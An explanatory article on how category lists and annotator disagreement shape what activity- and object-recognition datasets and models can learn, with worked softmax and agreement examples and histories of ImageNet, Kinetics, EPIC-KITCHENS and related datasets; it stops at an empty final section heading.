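# How labelling schemes and annotators shape what computer vision systems can recognise

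## How a list of labels limits what a system can recognise

Computer vision is the field of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. One of its long-standing tasks is activity recognition, in which a system takes a short video and names what the people in it are doing. Systems for this task have mostly learned these names from example videos that people labelled by choosing from a list of categories somebody else had drawn up. What a trained system can recognise therefore depends on what the list contains and on how the people applying it understood what they saw. For example, such a system can label a four-second clip of someone peeling a carrot as "peeling" only if the list includes that category.

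### From the kitchen to a label

Labelling the clip requires a label scheme, which is a set of categories with their names, definitions and rules for applying them. If the categories form a hierarchy (preparing food, peeling, peeling a carrot), the scheme is also a taxonomy. An annotator assigns labels from the scheme, while a describer says in their own words what the clip shows. Researchers treat the annotator's label as the clip's ground truth, meaning that they train or score a model against it. The term is a little misleading because a label counts as ground truth even if it is wrong.

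*The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2020) describes how free narration of 55 hours of home cooking was turned into a fixed list of labels. Thirty-two people filmed themselves in their own kitchens with head-mounted cameras, then watched the footage and narrated it aloud in any words they liked. Crowd workers transcribed the speech, translated it where necessary into English, and marked the start and end of each action. Software then picked out the verb and the nouns in each phrase. Many of the words were near-synonyms ("put", "place", "put-down", "leave" and "return" could all mean the same movement), and automatic clustering produced too many meaningless groups. The researchers therefore sorted the words by hand, revising the groups until they were satisfied, into 125 verb categories and 331 noun categories. They did this because the usual recognition methods assume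 that each example belongs to exactly one category, though they also wanted the field to move past preselected lists. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a much more finely narrated kitchen dataset, also converted free speech into a fixed vocabulary, and had to add nine verb groups and three noun groups for words that did not fit the inherited ones.

The label on the carrot clip therefore starts from whichever verb the narrator used. In *An Action Is Worth Multiple Words*, Kim, Moltisanti and colleagues (2022) found carrot peeling in this dataset under "peel", "cut" and "remove" (as in removing the skin). Suppose this narrator said "cut".

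### Why a classifier cannot output a label it was never given

A conventional classifier works with a closed list: a fixed set of labels from which its answer has to come. Its last layer computes one number, a score, for each label on the list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a list of N labels with scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of label k is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

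The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the list has only three verbs, and the scores for the carrot clip are 2.0 for "cut", 1.0 for "wash" and 0.1 for "take", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. These sum to 11.21, so "cut" gets 7.39/11.21, or about 0.66, while "wash" gets 0.24 and "take" 0.10. The system outputs "cut" with apparently fair confidence.

If "peel" is added to the list with a score of 3.0, its exponential is 20.09 and the sum rises to 31.30. "Peel" gets a probability of about 0.64 and "cut" falls to about 0.24, although the video and the score for "cut" haven't changed. (In practice, adding a label means retraining the model on examples of it, which would also change the other scores.) The earlier 0.66 only measured how "cut" compared with "wash" and "take". Subtracting 10 from every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax probabilities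 don't show whether any label fits well in absolute terms.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tested a network that had learned to sort photographs into a fixed list of a thousand categories. It assigned an image of anything else to whichever known category scored highest, so a picture of rocks was labelled "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". Only a small fraction of such images received low probabilities for every category, so a probability threshold would miss most of them. Bendale and Boult's remedy estimates an extra probability that the input is unknown. Another, which *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023) applies to radio signals, replaces softmax with a function that scores each category independently, so that every score can be low at once. Both methods let a system decline to answer, but neither adds the missing category to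 its list.

The form of the list matters as well as its length. In EPIC-KITCHENS an action is a verb category paired with a noun category, so a model that predicts the two separately can predict a pair that was not in its training data. "Crush can" appears in the test videos but not in the training videos, though "crush" and "can" each do. In test videos from kitchens absent from training, 220 of the 634 actions were missing from the training data, and most of these were new pairings of verbs and nouns that did appear there. Image-text models such as CLIP can score how well any phrase fits an image, and multimodal language models answer in free text, so neither is limited to a closed list, though both learned from words that people chose.

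Even if "peel" is on the list, a clip whose ground truth is "cut" trains the model away from "peel". Training adjusts each score in proportion to the target minus the current probability, where the target is 1 for the ground truth label and 0 for every other label. With the four-verb list, this difference is 0.76 for "cut" and −0.64 for "peel", so the clip raises the score for "cut" and lowers the one for "peel". Other carrot clips, whose narrators said "peel", have the opposite effect. Over many clips, the model's probabilities drift towards the mixture of words that narrators used for this kind of scene.

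### The ceiling that disagreement puts on accuracy

That mixture limits how well any model can score. Suppose ten people watch the clip and five say "peel", three say "cut" and two say "remove". Stored as shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their answers form a soft label. Most datasets keep a single answer instead, and *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) models that answer as a random draw from the soft label. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of items on which the model's output matches the ground truth label.

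If the model outputs "peel", it matches with probability 0.5; "cut" matches with probability 0.3 and "remove" with 0.2. Varying the answer does not help, because the chance of a match is then a weighted average of those three numbers and cannot exceed the largest. The best possible expected score on this clip is 50%, even for a model that perceives the scene perfectly. For a dataset of M clips, writing $p_i(y)$ for the share of people who would give clip i the label y,

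$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_y p_i(y)$$

If we add a second clip, of someone opening a fridge, and everybody agrees on its label, the highest possible accuracy across the two clips is 75%. The remaining 25% is the Bayes error, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines as the lowest achievable error rate for a given distribution of data.

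Inoshita (2026) stresses in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that the ceiling is specific to a particular group of people using a particular scheme. If "remove" is dropped from the list and the two people who said it choose "peel" instead, the ceiling on the carrot clip rises to 70%. Merging all three verbs into "prepare" raises it to 100%, but that label conveys very little. The rule for settling disagreements also matters. If the ground truth is the majority vote of three random annotators, with three-way ties broken at random, "peel" wins about 56% of the time, and its share approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

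The ceiling is hard to estimate from real data because most items have only a few labels. Inoshita used a dataset of emotions in text with an average of 3.41 annotators per item. For seven emotion categories, the estimated minimum error ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the statistical method, which puts the estimated accuracy ceiling between 61% and 74%. Estimates can also be wrong. *Practical estimation* reports one estimated minimum error that is higher than the error an existing image classifier achieved, which can happen when the soft labels and the test labels come from different labelling processes.

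### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is very common. Say that two annotators sort 100 clips into "peel" and "cut". Both say "peel" on 70 and "cut" on 10, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. But each of them says "peel" 80% of the time, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*,

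$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Had the two annotators used both labels equally often and still agreed on 80 clips, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators; Kim and colleagues got 0.52 for kitchen verbs. A common scale would class that as "moderate", but James notes that researchers dispute the cut-offs, and kappa depends on how common each label is.

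A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not a ceiling on accuracy. On the carrot clip, two people drawn at random would agree 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time, while a model that always outputs "peel" would match a random person 50% of the time. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple model on labels from both. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, and the model's kappa with them about 0.35, because the model had averaged out the annotators' independent noise. In later simulations, models that lacked information the annotators used could fall below human agreement.

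Intersection-over-union (IoU) scores answers that can be partly right by dividing what two answers share by everything they cover together. If one annotator marks the peeling from second 2 to second 6 and another from second 3 to second 7, they share three seconds out of five, an IoU of 0.6. Damen and colleagues had four workers time each action, chose the timing that overlapped best with the rest, and merged it with its closest match if their IoU was above 0.5. These two timings, if chosen, would become a single segment from second 2 to second 7. IoU also works on sets of words. If the accepted verbs are "peel" and "remove" and a model outputs "peel" and "cut", they share one verb out of three, so the IoU is 0.33, whereas requiring an exact match on the whole set would give zero.

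### Four ways a scheme can distort

A labelling scheme can make even a careful annotator mislabel a clip, most obviously when it lacks the right category. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) lists all 400 actions in the first version of Kinetics, a widely used collection of ten-second YouTube clips. The list includes "peeling apples", "peeling potatoes" and "eating carrots", but not peeling carrots. Each category is a whole phrase, so a model limited to this list cannot combine "peeling" and "carrots" to make the missing category. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 700 categories, which added "peeling banana" and split "chopping vegetables" into narrower actions but did not add peeling carrots.

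Merging labels removes distinctions that a model could otherwise learn. The narrators of *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of first-person video, used 1,772 different verbs, which the researchers then grouped, putting "cut", "chop" and "slice" together as "cut". A model trained on the grouped labels is not taught to tell chopping from slicing. The level of detail in a scheme's categories is called its granularity. Some merging is unavoidable because many of the original words are too rare to learn from, but the lost distinctions can be recovered if the original narrations are kept, as they were here.

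Categories can also overlap, so that two labels on the same list are both true of one clip. Kim and colleagues give the example of "stir" and "mix", since stirring is one way to mix and shaking is another. A single-label scheme allows one correct answer per item, so a model that outputs "peel" for the carrot clip scores zero if the ground truth is "cut". A multi-label scheme would accept both verbs, but it costs much more to annotate. Kay and colleagues merged or dropped some overlapping categories, such as "riding motorbike" and "riding motorcycle". They could not do that for different actions that happen together, such as texting while driving, so they recommended checking whether the ground truth is among a model's five highest-scoring labels.

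Some categories suit only some people or places. The Italian narrators in EPIC-KITCHENS called their kitchen cupboards "armadietto" or "armadio", which crowd workers translated as "locker". The researchers noticed and merged "locker" into "cupboard". Otherwise, the dataset would have had a category for kitchen lockers that appeared only in Italy. A category with a universal name can have the same problem. By Carreira and colleagues' count, more than half of the Kinetics-700 clips come from North America and about 1% from Africa, so a model trained on them probably learns to recognise "making tea" mostly as North Americans do it.

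Annotators also make careless mistakes, such as labelling the carrot clip "wash", but a second check can correct these without changing the scheme. Damen and colleagues checked 300 random samples and found the wrong verb category in 3.3% and the wrong noun category in 6.0%. For object detection, where systems draw boxes around objects and name them, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) puts severe category errors at roughly 1 to 4% across several datasets. More careful annotators would make fewer of these errors, but they would still have no way to record a peeled carrot in Kinetics-400.

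### Why the world does not supply the list

On the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's account, a better list of labels could not simply copy the kinds of thing there are, because categories form within a culture and serve to give the most information for the least mental effort. They are not arbitrary either, because the features people perceive come in clusters. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) criticised the habit in psychology and anthropology of treating the division of the world into categories as initially arbitrary. People favour the basic level of category, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "desk chair", an example from Noba's *Categories and Concepts*. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, describe how Rosch's group located this level by asking people to list the attributes of things named at several levels of generality.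 People could list very few for "furniture" or "vehicle", and far more at the basic level.

This gives designers of label schemes some guidance for objects, but less for actions. Kim and colleagues observe that annotators typically lack a consensus even on where jogging ends and running begins. The basic level also does not settle whose purposes a list should serve. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems in use, including, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the International Classification of Diseases and race classification in apartheid South Africa. They argue that whoever sets a category favours one point of view over another, and in the book's opening pages they call this inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". The danger is small in kitchen videos, but the EPIC-KITCHENS team made the same kind of choice when it filed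 "wok" under "pan", deciding that the difference would not matter for the people who would use the data.

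## Where the category lists came from: evidence in dataset papers

Researchers who release a dataset usually publish a paper with it, describing how they chose the categories, found the images and recruited the annotators. These papers are good evidence of where a category list came from and, often, of which categories were dropped. They are much weaker evidence of how omitting a category affects a model, because measuring that requires training and testing the model.

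The table covers nine lists from seven projects. ImageNet contains photographs of objects, and a competition based on it used a shorter list. imSitu contains photographs of activities, and the other five contain video. ActivityNet, Kinetics and AViD use clips from the web, while participants in EPIC-KITCHENS and Consented Activities of People (CAP) recorded new ones.

| Dataset | Year | Categories | Source of the list | Source of the images |
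|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | 5,247 | Nouns in WordNet | Image search engines |
| ImageNet challenge | 2010–2014 | 1,000 | Random draw from ImageNet, then manual changes | Flickr and other search engines |
| ActivityNet | 2015 | 203 | American Time Use Survey | YouTube and similar sites |
| imSitu | 2016 | 504 | Verbs in FrameNet and PropBank | Google Image Search |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 400 | Older datasets, motion-capture file titles, crowd workers, the researchers' own ideas | YouTube |
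| EPIC-KITCHENS | 2018 | 125 verbs, 331 nouns | Free narration by the people filmed | Participants' own kitchens |
| Kinetics-700 | 2019 | 700 | Kinetics-600, EPIC-KITCHENS and other datasets, the researchers' own ideas | YouTube |
| AViD | 2020 | 887 | Kinetics and two other datasets, annotators' free text | Flickr, Instagram, Youku and other sites |
| CAP | 2022 | 512 | Six datasets, a list of daily activities, the researchers' additions | Phone recordings in 33 countries |

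### Nouns from WordNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. WordNet has around 80,000 sets of nouns. By 2009 the team had collected photographs for 5,247 of them, in twelve branches such as mammals, vehicles and fruit. The mammal branch had 1,170 categories, including 147 for dogs, and the furniture branch had 197.

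For each category, the team queried image search engines with WordNet's English synonyms and their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about a tenth of the results from such searches show the right category, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read the definition of a category and marked which pictures in a set contained the object. They could reject a picture, but the team did not ask them what they would have called it.

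ImageNet took its categories from a lexicon, which made them finer than the ones people tend to offer unprompted. Deng and colleagues compared them with labels from an online game in which two players tried to type the same word for a picture. The players mostly settled on Rosch's basic level, such as "bird" rather than "sparrow". Finer categories are also harder to apply. Six workers disagreed about which pictures showed a Burmese cat, and two yes votes with no dissent meant a 97% chance that the label "cat" was correct but only an 83% chance for "Burmese cat". The team therefore collected more votes for the harder categories. When other people checked a sample of the accepted pictures, 99.7% were correct, but that figure doesn't count correct pictures that the voters had rejected.

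Most later work used a shorter list of 1,000 categories from the annual ImageNet competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that in the first year the organisers drew categories at random from those available and then removed the obscure ones by hand. No category could be a subtype of another on the list. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, dropping ones like "New Zealand beach" because the competition now required drawing a box around the object. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds of dog and three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) on the final list, and adds that the reasons for the exact choice are not entirely clear. The 2012 change accounts for most of the dogs, and the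 random draw could have included a groom but no bride without anyone deciding to.

### Verbs from a survey and a lexicon

Caba Heilbron, Escorcia and colleagues judged WordNet's verbs too ambiguous to serve as activity categories for *ActivityNet*, so they used the American Time Use Survey, which the US Department of Labor designed to measure how Americans spend their days. The survey's coding system has more than 2,000 example activities under 18 top-level headings. The researchers picked 203 of these examples from seven headings: personal care, eating and drinking, household activities, caring and helping, work, socialising and leisure, and sports and exercise. They say only that they made the selection manually. They name education among the neglected areas they wanted to cover, but it is not one of the seven headings.

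ActivityNet therefore took a list of activities and a hierarchy from the survey, but not its proportions. Caba Heilbron and colleagues cite the survey's finding that Americans average 1.7 hours a day on household activities and 18 minutes on sport and recreation as a reason to move away from datasets full of sport. Yet each category got roughly the same number of videos (137 on average), whatever share of the day it takes up. The household branch includes shovelling snow, fixing a mailbox and putting up Christmas lights, a sample of housework that fits Ohio better than Jakarta.

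In *Situation Recognition*, the paper that introduced the imSitu dataset, Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016) give the fullest account of what a category list leaves out. They started with 9,683 verbs from FrameNet, a lexicon compiled by linguists, and PropBank, a related one. A small group of trusted annotators judged which verbs people could reliably recognise in a picture, and kept 1,053. They rejected abstract verbs such as "presuming" and verbs that a picture can only hint at, such as "thinking". They also rejected technical verbs such as "blanching", because crowd workers were unlikely to know them. A cook could recognise blanching in a photograph, so its omission reflects what the crowd workers were expected to know.

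Five computer science undergraduates then searched Google Images for three pictures of each remaining verb and found them for 580 verbs. The researchers searched for common phrases containing each of these verbs and paid workers to pick out the pictures that showed it, but on average only 6.6% of the results did. In the last cut, the researchers dropped any verb that cost more than $120, which left 504.

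### How a video comes to count as an action in Kinetics

Kay and colleagues found no single list of visible human actions that was long enough. They combined categories from older datasets, such as ActivityNet, with the titles of motion-capture files, their own observations, and suggestions from crowd workers who had been shown mislabelled clips.

1. The team searched YouTube for videos whose titles matched the category name.
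2. An image classifier scanned each video for the two moments that looked most like tree climbing, and the team cut a clip of about ten seconds around each. The classifier had learned from Google Image Search, using the pictures that people who searched for "climbing tree" had responded to.
3. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched the clip without sound and answered the question "Can you see a human performing the action climbing tree?" They could choose yes, no or unsure.
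4. A clip needed three yes votes to get in, out of at most five. Three no votes removed it.
5. Once 20 clips in a category had been through this, the team worked out how many were genuine and dropped the category if the share was too low. The threshold typically started at half.
6. The team trained a classifier on the accepted clips, looked at which categories it mixed up, and merged, split or removed them. They also ranked the clips in each category by the classifier's confidence and checked the lowest-ranked ones by hand.

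Kinetics therefore selects videos by the uploader's title before anyone judges what they show. If a father films his daughter climbing a tree and calls the video "Summer holiday", Kinetics won't count it as an example of tree climbing. Workers vote only on whether someone else's name for the clip is acceptable, which is a lower bar than choosing the name themselves.

The voting rule also hides disagreement. If we ignore the "unsure" button, a clip that 70% of workers would say yes to gets in about 84% of the time. A clip that only 40% would say yes to still gets in about 32% of the time, and then counts as an example of the action like any other. The last check probably catches many of these, since doubtful clips tend to rank low, but a clip showing an unusual way of climbing a tree may rank low too.

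For Kinetics-700, Carreira and colleagues broadened the search for videos. They separated category names from search terms, so that "abseiling" could also turn up videos about "rappelling", and matched those terms against more than video titles. They also used software to translate the searches into French, Portuguese and Spanish; an earlier version, Kinetics-600, had tried Portuguese. The translations were mostly adequate, though "acting in play" became something like "acting in game" in Portuguese.

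The added languages raised Latin America's share of the videos but barely changed Asia's or Africa's. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) gives the share of videos uploaded from each continent, for the roughly 90% with a known location. Between Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-700, Latin America rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, while North America fell from 59.0% to 56.8%. Asia went from 11.8% to 11.5% and Africa from 0.8% to 1.0%; none of the added languages is native to either continent.

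Carreira and colleagues also published the yield of many categories, meaning the share of candidate clips that received three yes votes. Yields were high for "busking" (92%) and "shearing sheep" (86%), and low for "opening letter" (0.19%), "comforting" (0.36%), "whispering" (1.0%) and "getting into a car" (1.3%). Every category needed at least 600 clips, which would take about 650 candidates at the yield for busking and about 316,000 at the yield for opening a letter, before duplicates are removed. Most of the low-yield categories did not make the final list.

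Part of the explanation is duration. A video about busking shows busking at almost any moment, but opening a letter takes a few seconds, and the classifier can easily miss those seconds. Carreira and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits continuous actions and does badly with ones that have a beginning, a middle and an end, like dropping plates. Another part is what people upload and name. Smaira and colleagues later topped up the 123 scarcest categories, using synonyms and extra verb forms in all four languages. Still, only 5.4% of the candidates for "putting on shoes" and 2.8% of those for "coughing" passed the vote, though both are among the most common things people do.

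### Narration and its rules

Participants in EPIC-KITCHENS narrated their own footage, so the dataset needed no search engine, but the researchers had to make rules for turning the narration into categories. According to *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), which introduced the dataset, they kept only the first verb of each phrase, so "take the carrot and peel it" would count as taking. When a narrator said "it", the researchers filled in the noun from the previous phrase. They put a pizza cutter under "cutter".

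In 2025, *HD-EPIC* tried several open-source language models in the hope that they would be better at picking out verbs and nouns, but the models kept inventing things and grouped synonyms too inconsistently to be usable. The researchers went back to conventional grammar-parsing software and the existing synonym groups.

### Two attempts at geographic breadth

To collect videos from many countries, Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020), in *AViD Dataset*, began by pooling the category lists of three video datasets, Kinetics, Charades and Moments in Time. They blurred every face for privacy, so they had to remove actions such as smiling and brushing teeth. After merging duplicates, they had 736 categories. They translated these into 22 languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Japanese, and searched for them on several video sites.

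A model trained on Kinetics suggested two or three labels for each clip. Annotators could accept one, say that no action was happening, or type in a description. They marked about 100,000 of the 500,000 clips as "other", which suggests that the pooled lists fitted much of the world's video badly, although Piergiovanni and Ryoo discarded about half of those clips for poor labelling and other errors. Piergiovanni and Ryoo made another 159 categories from the typed descriptions, including "medical procedures", "gokarting" and "gardening". They give the total as 887, although adding 159 to the pooled lists gives 895. Kay and colleagues had earlier split their own "gardening" category into watering plants, trimming trees and planting trees.

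AViD's breadth is mostly in its videos. Its "greeting" clips, for example, show people greeting each other in different ways in different countries, which a model trained only on North American greetings might miss. But the searches for those videos began with translations of existing English category lists. An activity missing from those lists could be added only if it happened to appear in a clip and an annotator typed it in.

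In *Fine-grained Activities of People Worldwide*, Byrne, Castañón and colleagues set out to collect actions that people rarely upload. For their dataset, CAP, 780 people in 33 countries filmed activities on request with a phone app. The researchers compiled their list of activities from six datasets, including Kinetics-700, and from the Activities of Daily Living, a health-care list of the tasks needed for independent living. They removed anything complex, skilled or uncommon around the house, which ruled out most paid work. They then expanded the list by hand with similar activities. For example, they added putting on shoes and putting on a hat alongside putting on socks. The final list includes taking off a hair tie, sneezing into a hand, searching under a couch and closing a door with a hip, which a search of video titles would hardly ever find.

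The list also includes cleaning the lint trap of a tumble dryer, unloading a dishwasher and adjusting a thermostat, which assume a particular kind of home. Byrne and colleagues wrote the labels from their own everyday knowledge, reasoning that everyone is an expert in such things. They also showed each participant a model video of the activity before filming. The participants, in 33 countries, therefore contributed their homes and, within limits, their ways of moving, but they did not contribute the categories. The first year of filming concentrated on categories from a dataset of security-camera footage, and IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, supported the project.

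### What reviewers found across many papers

Two reviews look at whether these seven projects are typical. Gella and Keller (2017), in *An Analysis of Action Recognition Datasets for Language and Vision Tasks*, compared the number of labels, the number of verbs and the source of the labels in sixteen image datasets. Long lists of labels often contained few verbs. One dataset with 24 labels for people with musical instruments used only two verbs, "play" and "hold". Just four of the sixteen drew their labels from a linguistic resource such as WordNet or FrameNet. In most of the others, the researchers picked the labels by hand or kept to one domain, such as sport.

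Gella and Keller recommend taking verb lists from linguistic resources, partly because these separate the senses of a verb. German uses different verbs for riding a horse and riding a bicycle, so a dataset that labels both "ride" is hard to carry over to German. But their survey shows that using such a resource does not guarantee coverage. imSitu lacks "play", despite drawing on thousands of candidate verbs. Another dataset took 140 verbs from a lexicon but left out "dive" and "shoot". It included only verbs that occurred in the captions of one existing image collection.

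Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, asked what dataset papers leave out about people. They gathered 487 computer vision datasets and selected 113: the 13 with more than 4,000 citations, plus 100 sampled in proportion from datasets of faces, bodies and everything else. ImageNet had two papers, so they analysed 114 publications. For each one, they recorded up to 95 facts about how the dataset was made.

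Sixty-three of the 114 publications reported human annotation. Of those, 40 gave some description of who the annotators were, five reported their demographics, and four reported whether they received any pay. One of the five described a collection of children's facial expressions labelled by 100 undergraduates at Rutgers University's Newark campus. The researchers gave the students' average age, the split between men and women, and the shares who were African American, Asian, White and Latino.

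Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the field prizes impartiality over positionality, the way a person's social position and experience affect what they see and how they classify it. Dataset authors mostly treated differences between annotators as errors to control. The conclusion is an interpretation, and the three researchers describe their own backgrounds so that readers can take them into account. Their counts are less open to dispute, although one of them did most of the coding and they chose to cross-check a few datasets each rather than calculate inter-annotator agreement. Researchers may also have known who their annotators were without reporting it.

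Dataset papers also don't reveal everything about the categories. Crawford and Paglen found racial slurs by examining the person categories that ImageNet had inherited from WordNet.

### From the record to the model

Guessing a model's errors from the history of its dataset can mean predicting errors that don't occur or missing ones that do. Kay and colleagues checked some of the Kinetics categories in which one gender predominates. Most of the people playing poker were men, but the classifier correctly labelled every poker video with women players. They suggest that it relied more on the objects and movement than on people's appearance. The "crying" videos mostly showed babies, and the classifier misclassified many of those showing older people. Kay and colleagues call these checks preliminary.

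When Byrne and colleagues trained on videos from only their 100 most productive contributors, who had supplied 65% of the training data, their main accuracy measure rose slightly, from 0.453 to 0.471. They infer that having the same person perform many different actions helps with fine distinctions. The comparison does not separate countries, so it does not show whether geographic breadth matters.

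Piergiovanni and Ryoo tested that more directly. They trained the same kind of model on either Kinetics-400 or AViD and tested both on AViD videos. The Kinetics model classified 72.8% of North American videos correctly and the AViD model 75.2%. On videos from the rest of the world the scores were 64.5% and 73.5%, and on African videos 58.4% and 71.4%. The AViD model had some advantage because its training and test videos came from the same collection, but that alone would not explain why its lead was much larger outside North America. The test used only the categories that the two datasets share, about 397, so the gap comes from differences in the videos within each category rather than in the category names.

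## How far people agree when they describe the same picture or video

Researchers cannot tell from a dataset that keeps one label per clip whether a second person would have chosen the same label. To find out, they have to give the same clip to several people who cannot see one another's answers. How much those people agree depends heavily on the kind of answer requested, such as a category from a list, a set of verbs, a start and end time, or whatever word comes to mind.

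### Choosing activities and verbs from a list

In *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017) measured how often people confuse similar activities in Charades, a collection of 9,848 videos of everyday activities at home. They asked Mechanical Turk workers which of 157 activities were present in the videos, and looked at how often a worker picked an absent activity when a similar one was present. Workers confused activities with the same verb and different objects, such as holding a cup and holding a broom, 0.3% of the time. They confused activities with the same object and different verbs, such as holding a cup and drinking from a cup, 1.3% of the time.

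Both figures appear to be rates for a single pair of categories, but many categories share an object or verb with many others. "Holding a laptop" shares its object with 5 other categories and its verb with 18. If the average rates held for all of them, 100 viewings of someone holding a laptop would produce about 6.5 wrong verbs and 5.4 wrong objects, so the fourfold gap would mostly disappear. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct, since a person drinking from a cup is usually holding it.

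Sigurdsson and colleagues conclude that a verb needs its noun, and sometimes a preposition, to make a usable category, because "take medication", "take shoes" and "take off shoes" are three different actions. The drawback is that opening a fridge and opening a cupboard become unrelated categories, although the movement is much the same. Wray and Damen (2019), in *Learning Visual Actions Using Multiple Verb-Only Labels*, used verbs on their own. They picked one video for each action from three collections of head-mounted camera footage, all with kitchen scenes. Between 30 and 50 of the 2,939 workers saw each video and ticked every verb that applied from a list of 90. A verb's score for a video was the share of workers who had ticked it.

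The workers agreed about which verbs plainly fitted an action and which plainly did not. They disagreed about verbs for part of the action. When someone opens a door, "open" names the result and "pull" names the manner, while "grab", "hold" and "turn" describe what the hand does to the handle. Wray and Damen call these last verbs supplementary. Some workers ticked them and some did not, and neither group was wrong. When "crack" came up at all, workers agreed on it more than on any other verb. "Move" was among the five verbs they ticked most often, but it tended to get middling scores, presumably because nearly every action moves something and few people would call that its purpose.

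Which verbs overlap depends on the object. "Open" overlaps with "push" or "pull" for a door, with "turn" for a bottle and with "cut" for a bag. A dictionary is not much help in finding these overlaps. Wray and Damen found that WordNet links synonyms such as "pull" and "draw" but does not link "open" to "pull" or "hold".

Scores from one video may not suit another video of the same action, because one door may need a push and the next a pull. Kim and colleagues therefore collected verbs for each video separately in the EPIC-KITCHENS study that produced the carrot example. At least three annotators watched each clip and chose any verbs they thought fit, and the study kept the verbs that at least half of them had chosen. The 3,493 clips averaged 2.4 verbs each. "Take" often appeared with "remove", and "put" with "insert". In both pairs, the second verb is more specific about where the object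 was or is going. Annotators also chose very general verbs, such as "move" and "hold", for many clips that the original narrators had described with other verbs.

Several choices in that study affect how far the result generalises:

- The clips were ones that an existing model had got wrong, about 39% of the available set, so they probably contain more overlap than ordinary kitchen clips do.
- Annotators chose from the model's ten highest-ranked verbs plus the original label, and could not add a verb of their own.
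- The researchers found replacements for annotators who usually failed to pick the original label, taking this as a sign of inattention. That probably removed some careless people, and perhaps also some who would simply have used other words.
- The original label stayed in the final set whether or not anyone had chosen it.

The 26 annotators were mostly computer science students at one university, and their Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 comes from these conditions.

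Newer work reports about the same level of agreement, although kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable. For *VidOmni-Bench* (2026), annotators read long video captions one sentence at a time and marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. They gave the same answer 76.4% of the time, and kappa was 0.50, which implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. The researchers then settled the disputed sentences themselves, so models are tested against a single answer for each sentence.

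Agreement was much lower for footage from police body cameras. In *OmniEye* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 45.0% of the stretches of video when there were two possible labels and on 57.0% when there were four. Two people tossing coins to answer a yes-or-no question would disagree 50% of the time. Where an annotator had noted that nothing notable happened, the two disagreed only 10% of the time, but a reviewer would least need help with that footage. They disagreed 60% of the time on handcuffing or restraint and 68% on searching a room, though both figures are based on fewer than 30 mentions.

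### Marking when an action starts and stops

It is easier to mark the edges of an object in a photograph than the moment when somebody in a video finishes drinking. Sigurdsson and colleagues asked workers to mark again when activities started and ended, and compared their answers with the existing timings. In Charades the average overlap was 72.5% intersection-over-union, which is about the overlap between two ten-second segments that start 1.6 seconds apart. In MultiTHUMOS, a collection of sports videos, it was 58.7%. The Charades workers were typically 0.9 seconds out at the start of an activity and 1.4 seconds out at the end.

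Workers' segments overlapped more for longer activities, with a correlation of 0.50 between duration and agreement. This is partly because a one-second shift reduces the overlap of two three-second segments to 50%, but that of two thirty-second segments only to 94%. Workers also marked the start of longer activities slightly more accurately in seconds, so brief actions seem to be harder to time.

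People timing the same activity disagreed about more than its exact start and end. When Sigurdsson and colleagues ignored the uncertain zone around each start and end (a third of the activity's length on either side), the overlap between people's timings rose only to 79.8%. A second person's timing covered only 82.7% of the middle third of an activity. Leaving out the uncertain zones when scoring models raised the scores a little but did not change which model came first.

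*HD-EPIC* kept or merged the timings that overlapped best, much as EPIC-KITCHENS did, but added annotators until their agreement score reached at least 0.3. This gives a sensible segment for training, but the finished dataset contains only one start and one end for each action, not the spread of the annotators' timings.

### Naming things freely

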